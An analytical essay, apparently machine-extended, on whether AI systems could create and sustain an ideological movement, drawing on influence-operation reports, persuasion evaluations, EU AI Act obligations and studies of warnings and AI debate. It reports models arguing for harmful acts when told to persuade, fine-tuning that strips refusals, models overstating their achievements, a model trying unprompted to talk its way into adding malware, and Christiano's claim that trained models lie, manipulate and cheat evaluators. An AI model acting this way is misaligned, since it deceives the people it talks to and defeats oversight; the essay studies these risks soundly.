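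States have used AI to plan much larger things. DiResta reports that Iranian propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft doctrine for their influence campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A state funeral can be powerful because it shows a crowd to the whole country. But the state already had the occasion and the audience, and could have held the funeral without AI. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports that all three countries use AI to plan propaganda campaigns, but gives no evidence that an AI's plans work better than a person's.

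There is no public case of an AI coming up with an event, making it happen and winning lasting adherents through it. There is stronger evidence of AI running accounts, writing articles and coordinating activity.

That lack of evidence doesn't rule out attempts that nobody noticed. OpenAI sees what people do with its own models, but agents running on downloaded models leave no records at an AI company. The operations that investigators catch may also be the careless ones. Linvill told NPR that the Russian operators' habit of using ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get them caught. However, a movement with thousands of committed members would be hard to miss, even if nobody could tell that an AI had started it. The lack of evidence is therefore a stronger reason to think that no AI has yet built a large movement than to think that none has tried.

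### Keeping a campaign going

An AI can easily keep posting for a long time. The Iranian operation placed articles for about 15 months, and boredom does not limit AI agents. Finding out what is working and changing course is much harder, because the obvious measures of success are easy to fake.

The people in these operations faked evidence of their impact for their own bosses. CNA reports that the operators of Dark Clark asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved, and that the Iranian operators used a deceptive calculation to measure their impact. Suppose a campaign tries ten tactics and two work, but the staff report those two and four of the failures as successes. A manager who divides the next budget equally among the six reported successes will spend two thirds of it on tactics that failed.

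An AI that ran the whole operation would have no salary to protect by exaggerating its results, and it could read the responses to every post itself. This could be a bigger advantage than writing faster. But AI models also sometimes overstate what they have achieved, and even an accurate count of likes would be weak evidence that anyone had adopted a belief. To measure adoption, the AI would need to track people's behavior for months, including offline.

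It would also need people who stay involved. Dark Clark created a group that lasted for a while. Its fake think tank, the Social Research Center, employed researchers in Latin America who conducted interviews and wrote original reports. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that it produced more than 60 articles, many of them legitimate research. OpenAI found no sign that the employees knew they were working for Russians.

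An AI with money could probably hire people in the same way to do things in person that it can't. But the Social Research Center's staff stayed because they were paid, and they could hardly recruit others to a cause they didn't know they were serving.

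## Would rivals, platforms and safeguards hold it back?

An AI-run campaign needs a model that will argue for its doctrine, but AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A campaign that gets past those refusals still faces company and government rules, a sceptical audience, and rivals with their own AI.

### Models that refuse

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model tries to persuade someone, not whether it succeeds. This let them test causes that would be unethical to promote to real people. They told each model to argue for a statement to a simulated user who initially disagreed with it, and another model judged whether the replies attempted to persuade. The judge agreed with human raters 84% of the time. The 600 statements ranged from harmless opinions about cake,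 through political controversies and conspiracy theories, to acts such as kidnapping and mass murder.

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o refused every request for direct help with 100 clearly harmful acts, but when told to talk someone else into those acts, it tried in 59 cases. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in about 30%. The researchers told Google about their results, and they report that the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was already more than 50 percentage points less willing than earlier ones.

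That improvement did not last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the harmful acts, but Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time. When Gemini reasoned for longer, the figure fell to about 25%. Companies can evidently train this behaviour out of a model, but they don't always do so, and a new release can undo earlier progress.

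Even the more cautious models would help with most ideologies. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for weakening human control of AI. Most of the models in the 2025 tests also argued freely for controversial opinions, and a new movement's doctrine would probably resemble a controversial opinion much more than an invitation to commit murder. Forbidding models to argue for such opinions would be hard, because students, journalists and campaigners have good reasons to want the best case for a view.

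The test also depends on someone telling the model to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) removed that instruction and found that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, never tried to persuade on the clearly harmful topics, even after researchers altered its internal activity to give it an "evil" persona. This is only mildly reassuring about an AI with its own aims, because the model had no goal that persuasion would have served.

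Refusals offer the least protection when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can train the model further until it stops refusing, and the company can neither monitor nor withdraw that copy. Kowal and colleagues showed how little training this can take, though they used OpenAI's service for customising models, where OpenAI could still block customers who do this. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of requests before the training, depending on the type of harm, and at most 3% afterwards.

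Some open-weight models hardly need modifying. In a student project, Begmuratov found that four of them argued for conspiracy claims 85% to 100% of the time. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 open and closed models from nine companies on four kinds of risk. For seven of the companies, harmful manipulation had the lowest score of the four. On a scale where 100 is safest, Anthropic scored about 60 and Mistral about 27. These scores are rough. The researchers reworded the test questions to stop models relying on memorised answers, and a human rater who checked 16 of the reworded manipulation questions thought that half no longer tested the same harm.

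### What companies and regulators track

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The chapter defines harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or important decision-makers. Persuasion counts as well as deception, so a campaign might qualify even if all its claims were true.

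Signatories have to define at least one measurable level of manipulative capability that their model has not yet reached. For risks outside the four, they can use another standard if such levels are unsuitable. They must also try as hard as a malicious user would to draw out the model's abilities, and give testers a version with as few safeguards as possible. If the risk is unacceptable, they should not release the model.

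Choosing the level is difficult. A company could base it on how many points a model shifts opinions in a conversation, but AI already beats expert humans on that measure without having built a mass movement. The company could instead base it on a model's ability to build a movement, but nobody knows how to test that safely. The code leaves the choice to the company, which could pick a level that its models are unlikely to reach.

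The companies' own frameworks differ on persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the severe risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in its October 2024 policy but said persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

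Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro show how hard such a threshold is to apply. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google found that the model tried to manipulate people more than its predecessors did, but saw no evidence that it was more effective. On average, though, the odds that someone changed their belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5. The test had too few data points to tell whether the increase was real, so it can't rule out that the new model was more effective.

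The code may reduce these differences. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the code's signatories, so all three have agreed to define a level for manipulation, even if their earlier policies left it out. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate the providers of these models, order changes and impose fines. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's first formal requests, in late August, covered security, outside testing, the monitoring of models after release, copyright and training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It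 is not yet clear whether regulators can judge a company's test of manipulation, let alone its effect on the public.

The Act now also requires chatbots to identify themselves as automated, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Disclosure probably won't make a chatbot much less persuasive, since Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive when people knew it was an AI. The rule could be more useful against AI swarms that pose as ordinary citizens if their operators obeyed it, but a foreign intelligence service running a downloaded model presumably wouldn't.

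### Warning people first

Preparing the audience does not require the campaigner's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning of a few sentences that AI can be confident but wrong, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI generally argued against the person's initial view, and the researchers randomly chose who saw the warning beforehand. Without the warning, opinions moved an average of about 8.4 points towards the AI's side on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this movement by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. Some people in the second study also learned which side the AI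 would take, but this had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. The warning did not significantly reduce overall trust in AI.

That is a large effect for such a short text, and a short warning also protected AI agents from mind viruses. But the effect may depend on the subject, since advance notice made no detectable difference to the conversations about conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts*. People who expect a one-sided case may discount it when a political question has good arguments on both sides, but still accept a fact they can check. Orchinik and Rand also caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

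The participants also read the warning just before the conversation. People who saw it every day might stop noticing it, as they do with cookie notices. An owner who wanted to use an assistant to spread an ideology would also have no reason to display it.

A warning would also do little once people began recruiting their friends. Suppose an AI could win a movement's first 1,000 members, and a warning reduced this to 500. If the movement then grew by 40% a year through members' own contacts, the warning would delay it from reaching any given size by only about two years. A warning could do much more if it kept the movement too small to start growing.

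### Arguing people back out

AI can also counter an ideology's claims after people have accepted them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and roughly a quarter of the believers no longer leaned towards the theory. The effect had not faded two months later, unlike the shifts in political opinion that mostly disappear within months. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell slightly.

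Later experiments have supported the main result. For example, the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Much of this follow-up comes from the same group of researchers, so confirmation by independent teams would add more than another study from that group.

The same skill can also promote false beliefs. In research released in early 2026, Costello and colleagues, including several people who worked on the Attempt to Persuade Eval, had 2,724 Americans talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model was as good at increasing belief as at reducing it, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. But a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs, and GPT-4o became much worse at promoting the theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

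A defender therefore seems to have an advantage when an ideology rests on false claims. But the participants in these experiments had agreed to talk, whereas a defender has to reach believers who may not want a correction. Facts are also less useful against a doctrine that rests mainly on values, such as the belief that people owe more to their nation than to strangers.

### When both sides have AI

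Besides cancelling out two persuaders' effects, competition might help people judge which one is right. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had pairs of AI models argue for opposing answers to questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% with no help. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the models more persuasive, for example by having them draft several arguments and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. This is probably because a correct answer is easier to defend against a skilled opponent.

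That is good evidence that rivalry can favour the truth, but only under helpful conditions. Each judge heard both sides, each question had a right answer, and the judges could see which quotations from the story were genuine. If adherents of an ideology consult only their own side's AI, as Barnes feared, they won't hear even a much better opponent.

Reach may therefore matter more than the quality of the model. Suppose two rival AIs each talk to half the population and move their listeners 10 points in opposite directions. Average opinion stays the same. If one side's model improves and moves people 12 points, the average shifts by one point. If the models remain equal but one side reaches 80% of people and the other 20%, it shifts by six. This calculation assumes that people will listen to whichever AI reaches them, which Kalla's eight-week experiment gives some reason to doubt.

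The owner of a social network has a different advantage, because it chooses which people and posts users see. Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested this with about 5,000 American users of X during 2023, in a study published in 2026. Over seven weeks, users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on some issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off.

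An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election found no detectable change in political attitudes after users spent three months without the usual algorithm. The two results are compatible if a platform's influence lies partly in the connections it has already created. In that case, a new owner or regulation might not undo the effect of an owner who used the platform to promote an ideology. But users in the X experiment did not change their party loyalties, so it is stronger evidence that a platform can influence opinions and attention than that it can change identity.

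### A slow effort across many accounts

Platforms remove fake accounts when they find them, but a campaign could be hard to recognise if each account did very little. If 1,000 AI-run accounts mostly chatted about other things and each mentioned a doctrine once a fortnight, they would mention it 26,000 times a year. Someone who read a single conversation would usually see no mention of the doctrine, and any mention would look like an ordinary person's opinion.

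A test of one conversation, however accurate, can't measure an effort to spread an ideology. The Attempt to Persuade Eval normally lasts three rounds. In ten-round tests, attempts to persuade became less common because the discussions drifted off the subject, and Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not capture an AI that built up trust before using it to persuade. The EU code gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for testing most risks. That is enough to run a good persuasion experiment, but not to see whether people join a group, stay and recruit others.

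A slow campaign might be weak, because people's opinions would drift back between messages. A campaign that spent months building friendships, habits or communities would be harder to catch, and these might outlast the effect of its arguments. Kalla's experiment comes closest to testing slow influence, but it followed people using one chatbot that argued about one policy.

Finding such an effort would probably require companies to combine what they know. An AI company can see what its model writes, unless the accounts run on a downloaded copy. A social network can see which accounts repeat a message and who responds. Both might miss that some of those people have started meeting in person. The EU code suggests watching forums and social media for patterns of use after a model's release. To detect a growing ideology, investigators would have to follow the same communities for months and check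 whether people's behavior was changing as well as their posts.

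## Why current systems are judged weak, and whether that will last

No investigator has yet found a mass movement that an AI built. Some people expect one soon, and others think lasting limits rule it out. A middle view is that today's AI can't build one, but no known permanent barrier would stop a better system. If so, how long that stays true depends on what is holding AI back, because some weaknesses are much easier to fix than others.

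The most detailed assessment of current AI systems is Linch's, written in October 2026 for Forethought, a research group that studies how to handle rapid AI progress.

### Four levels of ability

Linch uses "persuasion" much more broadly than the experiments do, to mean changing someone's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity so that they do what you want. This includes deceiving people, building relationships with them, influencing whole populations, making a subject attractive or unpleasant to think about, and discovering new ideologies and religions. It therefore covers most of what spreading an ideology involves.

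Linch then describes four levels of ability, while admitting that they are crude:

1. The median human.
2. The median professional doing their own job, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat negotiating.
3. The best humans, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, or Bill Clinton discussing politics in person.
4. Superhuman ability, meaning clearly better than the best humans in several important ways.

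Linch's best guess is that current AI is somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Even professional ability would not be enough to spread an ideology on demand, since the typical marketer has never started a movement and probably couldn't.

This seems to conflict with the contest in which AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. Linch accepts that Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI was better at a narrow task in a contrived setting, but gives more weight to what has happened outside the laboratory, where an AI with professional ability across the whole range of persuasion should be getting professional results.

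Linch doesn't see those results. Programmers have taken up AI tools made for their work, such as Claude Code, but nothing comparable seems to have happened in sales, marketing or diplomacy. As of March 2026, sales emails to strangers still appeared to do worse when AI wrote them. Many hackers use AI, but few attacks seem to rely on AI tricking people. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos tried on its own to talk its way into adding malware to open-source software, and failed. Linch gives little weight to that one failure and more to how rare such attempts are.

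Some evidence suggests that current systems are not so weak. In a piece published by Forethought, Linch observes that AI mostly wrote three fifths of the winning stories in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Linch also counts Spiralism, the belief system that grew up around the "spiral" personas, as a real achievement, since most would-be prophets never attract as many followers. But those personas came from GPT-4o, an older model. If newer models were close to the best humans, there should be many more AI religions by now.

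Linch thinks it very unlikely that, as of mid-2026, AI systems are secretly succeeding at spreading an ideology on a large scale, because big operations leave traces and because models don't seem good enough at strategy and long-term planning in other tasks.

Linch is probably right that AI is much weaker in the real world than in experiments, but the evidence doesn't clearly show that it is weaker than professionals. Linch has no direct measurements of how much the persuasion industries use AI. A bigger problem is that low impact doesn't show AI is worse than professionals without a comparison to people doing the same job. Human canvassers also have small effects, and the Russian staff of the Internet Research Agency had no measurable effect on American opinion. If professionals achieve little under these conditions, AI could match them and still achieve little. AI did worse than humans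 with the sales emails, but far better than most humans on Reddit.

A single level also doesn't show large differences between skills. An AI that argues exceptionally well but can't keep a group together might average near the level of the median professional, even though its movement would fall apart.

### Learning about people from text

Current systems are much better at conversation than at the other skills needed to spread an ideology, probably in part because language models learn about people mostly by reading what people have written. That prepares them to predict what someone will say or do but gives them little practice at changing it, just as a person could read every book about running a trade union and still handle their first strike badly.

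Developers do train models partly on human reactions, by rewarding the answers that people prefer. This mostly teaches a model to give satisfying answers. It doesn't teach the model to notice that a volunteer is losing interest, try something, see that it made matters worse, and try something else a week later.

Lack of practice seems to explain current systems' weakness better than lack of knowledge does, given how well GPT-6 Astra forecasts the results of experiments. But each forecast concerns one planned intervention, while a campaigner has to choose the next move after seeing how people reacted to the last one.

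Training may also accidentally teach models some manipulation. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, present lectures by Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback. He argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Even if he is right, deceiving an evaluator for a few minutes is very different from keeping someone committed to an ideology for years.

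### One result every six months

Barnes expected AI systems to become capable of persuasion before long-term planning because they need quick feedback to learn. For the same reason, they are far behind at campaigning compared with coding. A system can quickly find out whether its program passes the tests, but a campaign might give one result after six months, and even then nobody may know what caused it.

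Suppose an AI wants to find out whether a new approach raises its success rate from 10% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, it must try the old and new approaches about 690 times each, or 1,380 times in all. One copy of the AI, making one attempt at a time around the clock, would finish in under ten days if each attempt were a ten-minute coding task, but would take 690 years if each were a six-month campaign.

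Running 100 campaigns at once would cut this to about seven years, but the AI would need 100 populations that didn't influence each other. Results can also be misleading. A campaign might gain members because a factory closed, or fail because a rival did unusually well that month. If one result in five makes a good approach look like a failure or a bad one look like a success, the AI needs about five times as many attempts.

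People disagree about how hard it is to get training data for persuasion. Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* calls persuasion a natural, profitable and easy-to-train-for use of AI, while others expect good data to be extremely expensive because developers would have to hire so many people to practise on. Each side may be right about a different task, since developers can't learn from Barnes's cheap ten-minute conversations whether someone later joins a group, stays for two years and recruits a neighbour.

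Slow feedback would explain why AI became good at arguing before it became good at organising. Another possible explanation is that language models are good at conversation simply because their entire training consists of producing text.

### Decisions that are hard to score

Running a movement also involves many decisions that can't be checked against a right answer, such as whether to accept a compromise, expel a popular troublemaker, or keep quiet during a scandal. Historians still argue about such choices a century later. Developers can't easily train a model to make these decisions well if they can't tell which ones are good.

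Extra thinking time is also less useful when progress is hard to recognise. In a November 2026 article for Forethought, James Tillman describes models that keep improving when they spend far more computing power on a problem than they spent on any single problem in training. He expects this to be easiest in areas like mathematics and hacking, where a model can tell whether it is getting closer to a solution.

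An AI writing a speech shows why this matters. Suppose it writes $N$ drafts and keeps the one it rates highest. If the drafts' ratings and true effectiveness both follow bell curves, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the chosen draft is on average

$$\rho \times E_N$$

standard deviations better than a typical draft. Here $E_N$ is how far the best of $N$ random draws usually lies above the average, which is about 2.5 for 100 drafts and 3.9 for 10,000.

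An AI that judges speeches well, with $\rho = 0.9$, would go from 2.3 to 3.5 by writing 10,000 drafts instead of 100. One that judges them poorly, with $\rho = 0.2$, would go only from 0.5 to 0.8. The hundredfold increase in drafts helps the good judge about four times as much.

A developer could instead reward the AI for something easy to count, such as followers, but the AI might then learn to buy them. Penalising this may not solve the problem. Christiano and Wiblin report that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly.

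### Standing, bodies and long relationships

Entrepreneur's opinion piece *The 1 Skill AI Will Never Master* argues that AI will never persuade by itself, because it can't read tone or body language and has no warmth or charisma. This is already wrong as a general claim, since AI has changed people's minds and raised money for charity in experiments without human help. But those experiments used text, so the human persuaders couldn't use their voices or faces. A good canvasser talking to someone in person might still be more persuasive than an AI.

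For some kinds of influence, a long track record matters more than a physical presence. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a small program that many computers rely on. After about two years, the maintainer trusted Jia Tan enough to share control of the project. In early 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden way for attackers to break in. An engineer discovered it, partly by luck, before it had spread widely. As far as anyone knows, Jia Tan did all of this online and never met the maintainer.

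An AI could in principle earn trust in the same way, but it would have to behave consistently for years, remember what it had told each person, and be useful the whole time. Few AI agents have had the chance to try. An invented persona can also easily lose that trust if people want to meet it or know who else can vouch for it.

Lacking a reputation can sometimes help an AI. Forethought's assessment points out that bodies and reputations also limit human persuaders. A preacher who tells each congregation something different will eventually get caught, and will find it hard to start again. An AI can drop a persona and make another. This helps with spreading rumours, but much less with leading people who have given up their free time and want to know their leader will still be there next year.

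### What tests may miss

Part of the apparent weakness could come from the tests. Persuasion tests may be poor at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Researchers usually can't let a model lie to people about things that matter to them, follow them for months, or use what it knows about their private lives.

Two evaluations of GPT-4o suggest how large the gap might be. OpenAI had the model write arguments like those on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and contractors who rated them alongside human arguments placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile. In the covert experiment that Zurich researchers ran on the forum itself, its accounts reached the 98th percentile, about 1.3 standard deviations higher on a bell curve.

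The Zurich researchers got this result by deceiving people who had not agreed to take part. Besides the personas posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, one claimed to be a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. After a public backlash, the researchers scrapped the study.

Linch accepts that the experiment was unethical, but thinks this makes it a more realistic test of dangerous persuasion, because someone using AI to deceive the public won't follow research ethics either. This is a fair point, since a laboratory test in which the model has to be honest may badly underestimate what a dishonest operator could do with it.

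The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from deception, though. OpenAI's contractors judged the quality of arguments, while the forum's users decided whether their own minds had changed, and a mediocre argument can change a mind if it comes from the right person. The human comparison groups may also have differed, since many Reddit users write a quick reply and leave. The forum is also unusually easy to learn from, because people there award a point, called a delta, to anyone who changes their view, so a persuader gets a clear result within hours.

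Linch doubts that tests miss much of AI's persuasive ability. AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology, so if GPT-4o had matched professional persuaders two years ago, people would have noticed by now. Newer models are only somewhat more persuasive, judging by the contest with experts and by users' ratings of chatbots, so today's models probably aren't far above professionals.

The second step is weaker. There may be a limit to how much anyone can change a stranger's opinion in ten minutes, in which case a much better persuader would score only slightly higher. User ratings of chatbots also measure which answers people like, which is a poor guide to which ones change their minds. Linch's argument is good evidence that no huge persuasive ability has gone unused since 2024, but weaker evidence about what the newest models could do over a longer period.

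### Reasons to expect improvement

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general. Since then AI has transformed mathematics, while persuasion outside the laboratory has changed much less. This suggests that companies have found it easier to improve AI where a computer can check the answers, but it doesn't refute Altman's prediction, because AI is not yet superhuman in general.

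AI agents can now complete much longer tasks on their own. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, AI would reach 1,000-hour tasks, or about six months of full-time work, in around 19 months.

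METR's figures don't show that AI could run a six-month campaign by then. The tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from ones with checkable answers. The hours also measure how much work a person would need to do. Much of a campaign consists of waiting to see how people react, and an AI that works faster still has to wait. But longer tasks require planning, memory and recovery from mistakes, as a campaign does.

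Developers could also train models specifically to persuade. AISI expects persuasive ability to grow with larger models, but perhaps more with better post-training, which fits the results of Hackenburg and Tappin. If most developers have been training for other things, the small gains since GPT-4o may reflect their priorities more than the limits of what is possible. But the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and opponents of a movement that has to last for years would have plenty of time to find the errors.

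Real users could provide the practice that models lack. A commenter on the forum post *my brush with superhuman persuasion* suggests training an AI on a large population of real people through affiliate marketing, in which a seller pays a commission for each sale. A purchase is a better measure than a like because the buyer has to spend money, but it is still a poor measure of belief. Subscription renewals and repeat donations to a cause would be more informative, but the developer would have to wait months for that data.

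More than a billion people now use AI. If one in 1,000 of them discussed a political question with it each week, that would be a million conversations a week, over 50 times as many as in the contest with experts. A company could look for messages in which users say they have changed their minds, and check what the same people say a year later. This would provide plenty of data, but collecting it would still be slow. The company would also be experimenting on people's political beliefs, and would risk scandal and legal trouble if it did so secretly.

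An AI can practise on simulated people at any speed. They are probably good enough for learning how to answer objections, but an AI that trained only on them would also learn to exploit errors in the simulation.

Future AI might also need less practice, which is a more fundamental reason to expect progress. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's view that there is a reasonable chance of AI "much better than humans at almost everything" within a year. The conversation also covers the claim that superintelligence will learn well from real-world experience. If it does, slow feedback will limit it less. Human leaders face slow feedback too, and some succeed with little practice. Lenin had one failed revolution to learn from, in 1905, along with a lot of reading and many years of arguing with other socialists.

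Some of what looks like rapid learning may be luck, since nearly all the revolutionaries who lived through the same events failed. Still, people clearly learn some political skill from a few unclear results, so an AI should be able to as well.

### Will progress in mathematics carry over?

Whether current systems stay weak depends largely on whether AI that improves at checkable tasks also improves at tasks that are hard to score. Tadepalli thinks persuasion is one of the few areas where researchers can look for an answer, because they can compare test results with what happens in elections and influence operations. So far, AI persuasion looks impressive in tests but not in the real world, which Tadepalli takes as a warning about other hard-to-score work, such as AI research.

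Some progress has carried over. Developers presumably did not build the models in the expert contest to win arguments about British policy, yet the models beat people who had spent years learning to argue. METR reports that models are also improving at hard-to-score tasks. But persuasiveness has risen far more slowly than coding ability since GPT-4o, so the carry-over is weak or uneven.

Elections are also a less clear test than Tadepalli suggests. When only 1.7% of voters answer a chatbot's text message, the low response rate does not show whether the chatbot has good judgement, since voters may ignore texts from human canvassers just as often. A better test would give human organisers and AI systems the same budget, the same kind of audience and several months, then compare how many people were still taking part a year later. For safety, the cause could be something harmless, such as a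 walking club.

AI's weakness looks more like a result of how developers currently train and use it than a permanent property of AI. Lack of practice and poor memory seem fairly easy to fix. Slow feedback is harder because more computing power doesn't make people change their lives faster, so an AI could overcome it only by learning much more from each attempt. It is reasonable to expect AI campaigners to improve, but the METR trend is a poor guide to when.

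### The five skills today

Progress will probably be uneven, because AI is already much closer to having some of the necessary skills than others. The levels below are rough judgements, since nobody has tested all five skills together.

| Skill | Best evidence | Present level | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting latent receptivity | Vivalt found that GPT-6 Astra forecasts the results of new experiments fairly well | Good at predicting average reactions to a stated idea; unproven at finding a demand that nobody has voiced | A test in which AI names unexpressed beliefs in advance and researchers see who adopts them |
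| Choosing or shaping ideas | Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved messages that spread among AI agents, though many lost their original content | Modest at predicting what will catch on; better at trial and error with other AIs | A quick and reliable measure of lasting adoption by people |
| Winning and keeping adherents | Hackenburg and colleagues found AI better than experts in text conversations, but most of the effect faded within months | Above expert level in a single conversation; unproven at keeping anyone | Long relationships, and evidence that converts make sacrifices and recruit others |
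| Creating or exploiting events | AI agents drew 23 people to a park with human help; state operatives used AI in campaigns that people planned | A useful assistant, but a weak organiser | A case in which AI chose an event, made it happen and gained adherents from it |
| Running and correcting a campaign | AI agents ran hundreds of fake accounts with little human involvement | Strong at producing and posting material; weak at telling whether it works | Measures of success that are hard to fake, and good judgement over months of opposition |
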